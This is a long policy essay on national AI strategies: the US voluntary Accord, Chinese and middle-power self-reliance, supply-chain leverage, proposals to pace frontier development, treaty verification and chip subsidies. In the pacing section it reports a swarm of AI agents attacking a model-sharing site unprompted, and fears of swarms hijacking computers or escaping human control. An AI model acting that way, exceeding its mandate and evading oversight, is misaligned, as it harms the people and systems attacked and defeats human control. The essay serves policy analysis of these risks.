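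Officials met the signatories again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The auditors will therefore start work before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the first real results will probably come after the Force has reported.

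### Objections at home

The Action Plan states no budget. Its recommendations use verbs such as "explore" and "prioritize", and an agency can do either without spending anything. Supporters can reply that American companies already spend far more on AI than their government does, and that what they need from it is permits, electricity and fewer rules. This is a good answer for data centres, which investors want to build anyway. It is weaker for research into how models behave and for government testing of them, because no company earns much from either.

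Critics also doubt that voluntary terms will hold. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord as an instruction to "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Senator Elizabeth Warren says Nvidia shows that technology billionaires can't police themselves. She spoke after her committee questioned the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a suspected Chinese spy and the risk to advanced chips. Representative Lori Trahan objects that the Force has no lasting strategy authorized by Congress. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

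Mark Zuckerberg of Meta answers that the Accord is a starting point for standards across the industry. Clayton expects rules to grow out of dialogue, and he points to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. But both bodies can compel companies to comply under laws that Congress passed, so the comparison helps his critics more than it helps him. He gives a better reply in CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, saying the FTC or the Justice Department would act against wrongdoing. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it might face a deception claim, but such a claim wouldn't work against a company that sets itself low standards and meets them.

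A further objection is that the American lead belongs to a handful of private firms, whose interests can differ from the government's. When the White House pressed Anthropic to remove protections from its technology, the company refused, and the White House took a regulatory approach to it despite a general commitment to deregulation. Some executives now want frontier development to slow down. The usual reply is that private competition produced the lead, and that a state programme would be slower and would cost taxpayers a great deal. For emergencies, the Action Plan recommends contracts giving the Defense Department priority access to commercial computing. These would secure machines in a war but wouldn't make a company train a model it had decided not to train.

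Voters may be a bigger obstacle than any of these arguments. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Many communities also oppose new data centres, which they blame for higher electricity bills, and the infrastructure policy can't succeed without sites for them.

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Their leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, and some Republicans have joined them on bills to slow development. The Associated Press finds no consensus yet on which ideas could pass. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Measures that make the Accord's promises compulsory probably have the best chance, since six of the largest companies have already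 said they can meet them.

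## The case for self-reliance: China and the middle powers

Washington wants its allies to buy American AI partly because buyers find it hard to switch to another supplier. Supporters of self-reliance see this dependence as a risk and conclude that a country should own at least some of the AI it depends on. A country that rents its AI can lose it when the supplier's government objects or when richer customers bid up the price, and it has little say over what the models will and won't do.

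The best evidence for self-reliance comes from the United States. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Until then, American export controls had covered chips and tools but not access to AI itself, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards, but thought the problem too narrow to justify a recall.

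The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, as Addington reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). American customers had also lost access, so for those weeks they were no better off than foreign ones. But the episode showed that a foreign government can cut off access to a leading model in an evening, without warning the people who rely on it.

Evidence on prices is thinner. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* reports that rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half over two months earlier in 2026. One supplier delayed a startup's chips by three months, despite a signed contract, after a larger buyer offered triple the price. The article's author has an interest in the conclusion because he works for io.net, which sells computing power, but a small country's universities and hospitals do rent from the same market.

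### China: wide adoption and open weights

The United States and its allies already keep the best chips and chipmaking machines from China. China's main AI policy is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council, its cabinet, issued in August 2025. Most of it concerns getting people to use AI. *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan*, from SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists targets of over 70% adoption of applications such as smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have an "intelligent" economy and society. Smart devices presumably include phones with AI built in, so China could meet much of the 2027 target as people replace their old phones.

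The initiative covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, according to Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025). In the translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), it also aims to expand the supply of data, compute and talent. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* adds that the government wants to open up datasets it has paid for and invest state capital alongside long-term private capital.

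In March 2026 the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy to 2030. Earlier plans tried to make China self-sufficient in technology, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) notes. Although the new plan is the first since the chip controls began, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the consultancy Kreab found that it refers to AI far more often than to integrated circuits and has a separate chapter on computing power. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) interprets this as a shift in how Beijing measures success, from making its own chips towards using AI throughout the economy.

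By contrast, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", considering that Chinese developers made seven of the world's 28 smartest language models at the time. Kreab and Caixin could both be right, since a government that mainly wants better factories can mention AI constantly without sounding as though it is in a race. In the contents list of EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the part on industry starts with upgrading traditional industries before turning to new ones.

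Adoption helps self-reliance because a large home market gives Chinese chip and model companies customers that no foreign government can take away. But this demand does not guarantee that Chinese fabs can make enough chips to meet it.

Chinese policy also favours open-weight models. A factory or city government that has downloaded one can run it without anyone's continuing permission, and developers can build on each other's work instead of spending scarce compute on repeating it. Open weights also attract users abroad, and Caixin credits low prices and open-source releases for Chinese companies' global market share. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) distinguishes defensive sovereignty, which protects a country from dependence, from offensive sovereignty, which spreads its technology and influence. Few countries can pursue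 both, but China does so through its open-weight policy.

Open-weight models give foreign users less security than it may seem. Nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded, but its developer can keep the next one closed. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns Europeans not to count on companies to keep releasing open weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

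Chinese leaders pair these ambitions with safety and control. *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a plan translated by CSET, promises a world-leading open-source ecosystem and stronger governance of safety and security in the same sentence. The translators note that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against threats, so the word alone doesn't show whether the drafters are worried about a malfunctioning model, a foreign attack or both. According to Geopolitechs, AI Plus also includes new AI legislation, tiered governance, and improvements to the existing system of security assessments and filings.

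The Chinese government thus keeps legal powers over AI companies that the American administration has mostly chosen not to seek. These powers are limited for open-weight models, because officials can assess a model before Chinese consumers use it but can't recall copies from computers abroad.

### Owning the inputs: the United Arab Emirates

The middle powers have money or technical strengths but far less compute than the United States or China. They can try to own as many of the inputs as possible, specialise in a part of the AI supply chain that others need, or pool resources with partners.

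The United Arab Emirates has tried to own the inputs to AI. Its 2017 AI strategy runs to 2031, and later national plans extend to 2071. The state invests through its sovereign wealth funds, backs a few chosen companies and makes decisions quickly. *The new playbook for AI leadership*, from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, credits this approach with rapid progress in building infrastructure and putting AI to use.

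The Atlantic Council gives the United Arab Emirates 17.5 points out of 25, which makes it an "advanced" AI power, one step below the top band. Researchers score fifteen measures from 1 to 5, using both international rankings and their own judgement. They then average the scores within each of five equally weighted pillars: strategic vision, governance, human capital, innovation and industry. The score describes how ready a country is to develop and use AI, but not how well it would manage if a supplier withdrew.

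The United Arab Emirates would probably manage badly on its own. It relies heavily on foreign talent, and its data centres need chips that American companies design and Taiwan makes, so buying hardware does not give the government control over future supply. Dealing with both the United States and China gives it more choice of partners, but the Atlantic Council finds that this has also reduced political trust in it and made its supplies less certain. Its data centres also strain energy and water supplies, and Iran has threatened its AI infrastructure during the regional conflict that began in February 2026.

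South Korea has a better chance of owning a full set, since Samsung and SK Hynix already make advanced memory there. *La soberanía en materia de IA es una ilusión*, an El Financiero article by members of a Cambridge University research team, describes the government's plan for a complete domestic "AI factory", from chips and cloud computing to data. But South Korea still has to buy its most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands.

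### Specialising: Britain

Britain has chosen to specialise. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech of April 2026, Kendall, then Technology Secretary, called AI the engine of economic and military power. DSIT's summary, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, describes a plan to back a few things that Britain does better than anyone and that are "so crucial that we can never be cut out". Candidates include frontier research, chips, skills and computing infrastructure. Kendall said the plan wasn't isolationist and Britain would keep using the best foreign technology.

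As with deterrence by trade, a foreign government will hesitate to cut Britain off if British companies can stop supplying something it needs, but only if it can't find a replacement soon. In *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, judges that Britain's strengths in chip design and AI applications give it little bargaining power of this kind, and less than other middle powers have.

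The British government isn't much of a customer for British technology either. IPPR examined £19.2 billion of public spending with the 150 largest technology suppliers. Companies with British headquarters received 42% of it, but only 15% went to firms that were also British-owned, employed mostly local staff and weren't reselling foreign products. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) explains that public money helps British AI companies get started, but without a large first customer they struggle to earn revenue and prove their products work. Public services then buy from established foreign suppliers, and the result may be "managed dependence" rather than sovereignty.

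In October 2026 the British government's science advisers warned that the country could end up as a "high-value AI customer" with no power to shape the technology. Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that they advised keeping access to the best foreign models while developing some domestic capability. One option is a publicly governed British model for researchers, startups and public services. This wouldn't give Britain leverage over anyone, but it could keep a hospital's systems running if a foreign model became unavailable.

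### Pooling: a coalition of middle powers

IPPR would rather Britain joined other middle powers, which could buy technology together and negotiate jointly for access to frontier models in a crisis. Darren Jones, a former British cabinet minister, suggests France, Germany, Japan and South Korea as partners. After the June cut-off, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", a reference to the company that several European countries built together to compete with American aircraft makers. She wants joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing.

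Cooperation so far is much smaller. Britain has technology partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan, but the German one includes a joint quantum project worth only £6 million, according to ITPro's *The UK is in prime position to become a global leader*.

A coalition would also have to decide what it could threaten to withhold. The obvious candidate is the lithography machine that only the Dutch company ASML makes, but Europeans would find it hard to use against Washington. According to El Financiero, the machine depends on optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany and light-source parts from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in the United States. None of the three countries can use this leverage alone. Each member would also be tempted to make its own deal with Washington. Britain announced a new AI partnership with the United States at the UN General Assembly in 2026, while British researchers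 were promoting coalitions. Pooling could still work despite these problems, but joint purchasing is a more realistic start than joint threats.

### Canada's 2026 strategy

Canada's national strategy, *AI for All*, came out in June 2026 and focuses mostly on whether Canadians can use AI. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) describes its six pillars, including protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy, empowering Canadians, and spreading AI among businesses. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, almost five times the 12.2% that said they did in mid-2025. It also promises free AI training for everyone, and up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young people by 2031.

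The government says more than 11,000 Canadians took part in its consultation, but they volunteered, so they may not resemble the people who most need training. Critics also complained that the strategy arrived without public debate. Das and colleagues tried to fill this gap by asking 3,200 simulated Canadians, each a language model with a profile from a real survey of adult skills, to rate 20 of the policies. They found that 99.5% of the ratings of support were in the upper half of the scale, but only 35.9% of the ratings of effectiveness were. Simulated people who had never used a digital device rarely expected to benefit. Language models tend to be agreeable, so the high support is weak evidence about real Canadians. The low expectations among simulated people without digital experience are more believable, because free training doesn't help someone who can't get to it or use it.

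A strategy built on adoption leaves Canada exposed to foreign suppliers. After the American order, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that relying too heavily on a few powerful AI tools was risky, according to Rambler's *Один запрет США вызвал тревогу в Европе и Канаде*. Canadian businesses that triple or quadruple their use of AI will have more to lose from the next order unless they can switch to another system.

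### What countries have and what their policies mention

A government that wants leverage has to know where its country sits in the supply chain. In November 2026, researchers at Cambridge found that most governments seem to overlook much of the leverage they have.

The comparison uses two lists. The first, from Liu and Turobov's records, shows which of the 137 elements each country has firms or production in. An element counts once however many firms supply it. For the second, the team read 117 policy and regulatory documents and noted which elements each mentioned. They also recorded whether governments proposed to fund each element, restrict it, monitor it, impose duties on it or make it easier, or merely stated a hope.

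Governments concentrate on a small part of the chain. About a third of the references concern four elements: public investment, standards, data governance and national datasets. A third of the elements don't appear in any of the documents. The neglected elements, such as materials, chip design, packaging and networking equipment, are mostly in the middle of the chain.

The mismatches in particular countries are striking:

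- Britain participates in 41 elements, but its AI policies mention three, according to Infobae's *Un estudio revela que un tercio de la cadena de suministro global* (2026). They omit British specialities in chip design and industrial gases.
- Japan has 101 companies in 69 elements, second only to the United States and ahead of China, according to Alto Adige's *Esperti, 'nessun Paese può ottenere la sovranità esclusiva sull'IA'*. Its AI policies also recognise only three. One Japanese company has 95% of the market for a material that AI chips need.
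- Germany's AI policies don't mention the optics and lasers on which ASML depends.

The numbers probably overstate the neglect. The team read fewer than three documents per government on average, and a government may cover chemicals or chip factories in an industrial policy that doesn't mention AI. Japan, for example, has offered subsidies for chip factories, so its officials know that chips matter.

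The number of elements a country supplies is also a poor measure of its power. A country that supplies a small share of twenty replaceable goods has no leverage, while the Netherlands has enormous leverage because it supplies one machine that is hard to replace. This difference between participation and leverage may be why the Cambridge team regards British chip design as an overlooked strength while IPPR thinks it gives Britain little to bargain with. A government that lists what its country supplies would therefore also have to estimate how long a customer would take to replace each item.

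The comparison firmly supports its researchers' conclusion that complete AI sovereignty is "impossible" for any country, including the United States and China, because every country's supply chain runs through other countries.

### The cost of a national stack

Most countries can't afford a full national AI "stack", from chips to applications. The United States and China receive about 65% of the world's investment in the AI value chain, according to a paper by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain, described in Computer Weekly's *Smart thinking needed for sovereign AI investment* (2026). Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't think more money would let Europe compete with models like Mythos. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says that the French developer Mistral has fallen far behind in two years, and that Europe lacks large data centres and enough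 electricity.

After this spending, the country would still depend on foreign chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells every country to build its own AI infrastructure, but most would have to buy the chips from companies like his.

Supporters reply that a country doesn't need to build the whole AI stack. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines digital sovereignty as being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict, which is a much less demanding goal than self-sufficiency. A country with its own chips and an open-weight model can keep running them after an export ban. Its equipment will age quickly, but it will have months or years to negotiate or find another supplier, whereas a customer who rents may have only hours.

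Röttger proposes securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by the threat of trade measures. The threat matters more than the contracts. A contract with a company wouldn't have helped anyone in June, because Anthropic had to obey its government's order whatever it had promised its customers. A government would hesitate to cut off its allies only if doing so harmed its own interests, so Röttger's proposal still depends on leverage.

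### Fragmentation and adoption

Self-reliance may also leave all countries worse off, since each pays more for worse systems if it duplicates what its neighbours have. The consultancy Oxford Economics expects strict sovereign AI policies to cost Asia-Pacific economies billions and to delay adoption by businesses, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project, warns that treating AI as a race encourages nationalism and discourages countries from working on shared problems.

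These arguments work well against closed national systems, but few middle powers propose those. The World Economic Forum recommends that countries decide layer by layer what to build and what to get from partners they trust. Relying on a few American suppliers also puts everyone at risk, as the June order showed when it removed two leading models worldwide at once. Hein wants Europe to have several providers of its own because companies may stop releasing open weights, but those providers would also make a loss like the one in June less damaging. Some duplication is worth accepting for a system that doesn't fail all at once, though nobody has worked out how much is enough.

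Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that European companies mostly put adoption and performance ahead of sovereignty. The EU already relies on outside providers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Forcing companies to use weaker local models could reduce their productivity more each year than an occasional interruption would. Many economists would add that most of the gains from a general-purpose technology go to its users.

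But adoption and ownership affect each other. A company can choose the best model for itself and leave the risk of a national failure to the government, and that risk grows as more companies do the same. ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports that a British industry taskforce backed by Microsoft and Cisco, both sellers of foreign technology, recommends fallback systems for public services that use hosted frontier models, starting with healthcare. The taskforce also complains that "sovereign AI" is often just a marketing label, and it would grade how much sovereignty each use of AI needs at each layer. Under such a scheme, an advertising agency could rent whatever model works best, while a hospital would need one that still runs if a foreign government objects.

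## The case for slowing down, from a lead or by agreement

Outrunning rivals and becoming self-reliant both mean building AI about as fast as a country can. Some AI developers and politicians instead want what they call pacing, which means developing frontier AI more slowly than money and chips would allow so that safety work can keep up.

Advocates of slowing down disagree about how to deal with a rival. Some favor pacing from a lead, in which the leading country extends its lead and then uses the extra time for safety. Others think the race itself is the danger and favor joint restraint, in which the rivals hold back together. People often confuse the two, partly because many supporters of one also want some of the other. But pacing from a lead involves trying to keep China behind, while joint restraint requires offering China terms it would accept.

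### Spending a lead on safety

The best-known case for pacing from a lead is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, and progress had become drastically faster. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

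Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the idea first circulated, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. Developers would use the time to align models with human values, study how they work internally and test them for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would still keep training new models.

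Amodei proposes three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
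- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them. Amodei, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), fears this for two reasons. Chinese projects would run the same risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided misalignment, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

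ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the US. On that estimate, the present lead would allow a slowdown of roughly half a year, but Amodei wants a year or two. He would make up some of the difference by enlarging the lead, mainly by denying China chips. However, he expects those measures to widen it over three to five years, and he expects a dangerous swarm within a year. Unless China also slows down, most of the extra time would come after he thinks developers need it.

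If the United States slowed down, China might well slow down too, since its developers learn a good deal from American models. Estimates of how much the United States would lose by slowing down vary. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) considers the loss acceptable because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead consists of. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and vehicles. This is a serious practical problem for Amodei, because a government that can't measure the lead can't tell companies to slow down by that amount. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI will obey the Chinese state while warning that it may obey nobody. That objection is weaker, since the passage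 Bauschard quotes covers both cases.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic should lead by example and draw competitors into a "race to the top" on safety, though he admits that a company at the front also speeds up the whole field. TheZvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are too low to justify the racing it encourages in others.

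### Holding back together

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They said their companies were close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and governments should build the option to slow it down. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, they wanted the US government to do this through international coordination. The letter is more cautious than its title suggests, since a government can build this option without deciding to use it.

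Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence of rapid progress towards automated research but are less sure how much automated research will speed up AI or how dangerous it will be. They propose setting thresholds in advance and, if a company crosses one, having the government give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work or to spreading the AI it already has.

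Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, compares winning an AI war to winning a nuclear war. In October he called for a treaty with five pillars in *US and China can't afford an AI arms race* (Khanna, 2026). At a hearing in December he listed the pillars as a global pause on recursive self-improvement, a global pause on AI that exceeds human capabilities, mandatory kill switches, mandatory audits and robust verification.

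At the same hearing, though, Khanna called losing the race to China "an economic and national security nightmare" and said Congress can't regulate or tax AI if Chinese models become the default, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He also conceded that a comprehensive treaty won't come soon under Trump. For now he proposes quicker steps, starting with protecting the internet from automated attacks.

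The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk about AI. When Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, he and Trump accepted a continuing dialogue but no binding rules, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*. Trump had posted that morning that he wanted to leave superintelligence exactly where it was, and that China took the same position. The White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which matters if each side is ready to sabotage the other. It would not limit what either side builds.

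Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, describes a much more ambitious version in a policy plan called "AI 2040". According to Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with him, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither has to race for fear of what the other is hiding. The project's later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules could come first. It argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from.

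### Whether giving up regulation wins the race

Opponents of pacing say that any rule that slows American developers helps China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". On this view, every extra month of speed does more for national security than removing any risk through oversight would. Abiri examines whether deregulation delivers the security it promises, not whether countries ought to cooperate. He argues that it delivers that security only if three assumptions are true.

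One assumption is that a lead lasts. Abiri thinks it can't, because AI is software and spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, and he argues against giving up permanent safeguards for such a short-lived lead. The United States may still have a useful advantage despite the small gap in test scores, because it has several times as much compute. But if Abiri is right, that also weakens Amodei's argument, because a lead that vanishes within months leaves little time for safety work.

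Supporters of deregulation also assume that rules slow innovation a lot. Abiri answers that well-designed rules often help, because companies hesitate when they don't know what they will be liable for. He says environmental standards produced Tesla and BYD rather than killing the car industry. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This research is decent support for audits and clear liability, but poor support for pacing, which is meant to slow developers down. Abiri also says that investment flows towards regulated markets. That is hard to believe of AI, because private investors put far more into American companies than into European ones, and Europe regulates AI more strictly.

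The remaining assumption is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri expects the opposite at every stage. In the near term, deregulation leaves cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation unchecked. Later, models could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, with fewer checks to stop them. In the long term, countries would rush to deploy systems that match or exceed human abilities and that they can't control. Each country drops its safeguards because the others might, which leaves all of them exposed to these risks.

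This is the most convincing part of his case, because a terrorist can turn an American model against Americans, and a lead over China doesn't prevent that. But American policy is more moderate than the position he attacks. The Action Plan keeps some of the checks he wants, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. His argument about fast diffusion also implies that one country can achieve only so much by regulating. If dangerous capabilities spread within months, they will soon reach countries without safeguards, so domestic rules would need to be followed by some kind of international agreement.

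### Cheating and verification

A rival might sign an agreement and secretly break it, and it could gain a great deal if the other country had stopped. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, doubts that Beijing would comply, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026).

Khanna accepts that the United States can't trust China blindly. El Diario NY's *Ro Khanna pide a Trump y Xi un acuerdo* (2026) describes his model as arms control, with international supervision and checks in data centres. He has written to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI asking whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency under a treaty, though he doesn't expect full answers.

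Inspectors can count chips much as they count missiles, but to enforce a pause on recursive self-improvement, they would also have to know whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to do AI research. An inspector who sees enough to tell the difference may also see commercial or military secrets. Counting chips is also difficult at present, since Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the compute smuggled into China differ more than fivefold.

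According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei wants any agreement either to have strong verification or to be so limited that breaking it wouldn't bring an overwhelming military advantage. The easiest agreement would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would require tests for acute risks, create a global standards body or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. A broad limit on the overall pace of AI would be hardest, because each side would have an enormous incentive to defect.

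This is a sensible way to start, but Khanna's treaty would be among the harder agreements to achieve, as would any that addressed the dangers that worry Amodei most. The Institute for Progress therefore wants the US government to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now, along with shared guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. The embedded evaluators could also help by showing what outsiders can check inside a laboratory.

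Whether a government wants to cheat on an agreement to slow down depends partly on whether it thinks it could control the resulting AI. In a letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Khanna wrote that neither country gains if humanity loses control of its own destiny. A government that believes this has a selfish reason to keep the agreement even if it suspects the other side of cheating, while one that expects to control a superintelligent system has a selfish reason to break it. Better evidence about how controllable advanced AI is could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspections.

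### The charge of containment

Beijing dismissed Amodei's plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang points out the apparent contradiction in Amodei asking for China's cooperation while trying to cut off its chips, computing power and access to models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University adds that Anthropic sells closed models and faces growing competition from cheaper Chinese open ones.

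Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, chose critics who suited it, but they are right on the main point. Amodei says openly that he wants to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Anthropic would also profit from weaker Chinese competition. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, though it doesn't make them false.

Supporters of the controls reply that China will negotiate only under pressure. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead partly for leverage in talks. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. But a threat produces a deal only if the country making it will hold back once the other side agrees. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls," which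 seems to rule out the most valuable concession Washington could offer.

Pressure also carries risks. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that Beijing can restrict the rare earths used in missiles and drones, and that American data centres need many Chinese components. Bauschard cites a 2025 report that warned Chinese leaders might attack American interests or move against Taiwan if they thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage.

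### What each view means for chips, compute and talent

Slowing down from a lead requires stricter chip policy than the United States has now. Amodei would ban sales to China of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. He would also crack down on chip smuggling, remote chip rental and unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. If countries agreed to slow down together, governments would care more about knowing where every large group of chips is. They could keep export controls at first and relax them as China allowed inspections.

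Anthropic says that democracies already have a substantial advantage in compute and mostly need to avoid squandering it. A government that slows down while in the lead would therefore keep building data centres but encourage companies to use more of their capacity for safety research. If countries agree to slow down together, new data centres can still run useful services, but they also let a country move faster if it abandons the agreement. Negotiators would probably want to inspect them and perhaps limit how many a country builds.

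Whether a government plans to slow down from a lead or by agreement, it has reasons to want more researchers. Recruiting them from abroad widens a lead and adds people who can work on safety. A treaty would need inspectors who understand AI well enough to recognise forbidden research, and the Institute for Progress wants national AI institutes to develop that expertise together. Limits on automated AI research would also leave more of the work to people, so a country that accepted the limits would have to compete harder for talent.

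## Whether subsidies can bring chip-making home

Racing, self-reliance and slowing down from a lead all require advanced chips, and Taiwan has over 90% of the world's capacity to make them, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). China claims Taiwan as its territory. In secret briefings, American security officials have warned executives from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that a Chinese blockade could cut off the supply, according to World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026). The chip shortage of 2021 lasted months and mostly involved older chips, yet a White House official estimated that it cost the United States about $240 billion, or 1% of GDP.

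Can public money move enough advanced chip production out of Taiwan, at a bearable cost and before a crisis, for a country to keep building AI systems if the island's factories stopped? The country doesn't have to make everything itself, since a plant in South Korea or Japan might also survive a blockade of Taiwan. But it needs access to every step of production, because missing even one would leave it with unfinished chips.

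### How each kind of support works

A grant pays part of the cost of a fab, usually in instalments as the company meets agreed milestones. Officials choose the recipients, so they can direct money to whichever production step the country lacks, but the negotiations are slow. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for such grants, and TSMC did not secure its award until late 2024.

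An investment tax credit refunds a percentage of what a company spends on a qualifying plant, without officials having to choose which companies to support. Congress raised the American credit from 25% to 35% in July 2025, but projects that start construction after 31 December 2026 do not qualify, which gives companies a reason to start early. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline.

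Government loans make borrowing cheaper. They help a newcomer with no profits much more than they help TSMC, which could borrow cheaply anyway.

A tariff instead makes it expensive to keep making chips abroad. Trump has threatened tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips, which a company could avoid by manufacturing in Arizona, as PC Gamer's *TSMC reportedly plots 2027 start date for its 3 nm US fab* explains. Tariffs cost the government nothing up front, but American buyers pay more for data-centre chips until the new fabs open.

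When a state buys shares, the company gets cash it doesn't have to repay. This can keep a struggling chipmaker building, but it doesn't make each chip cheaper to produce.

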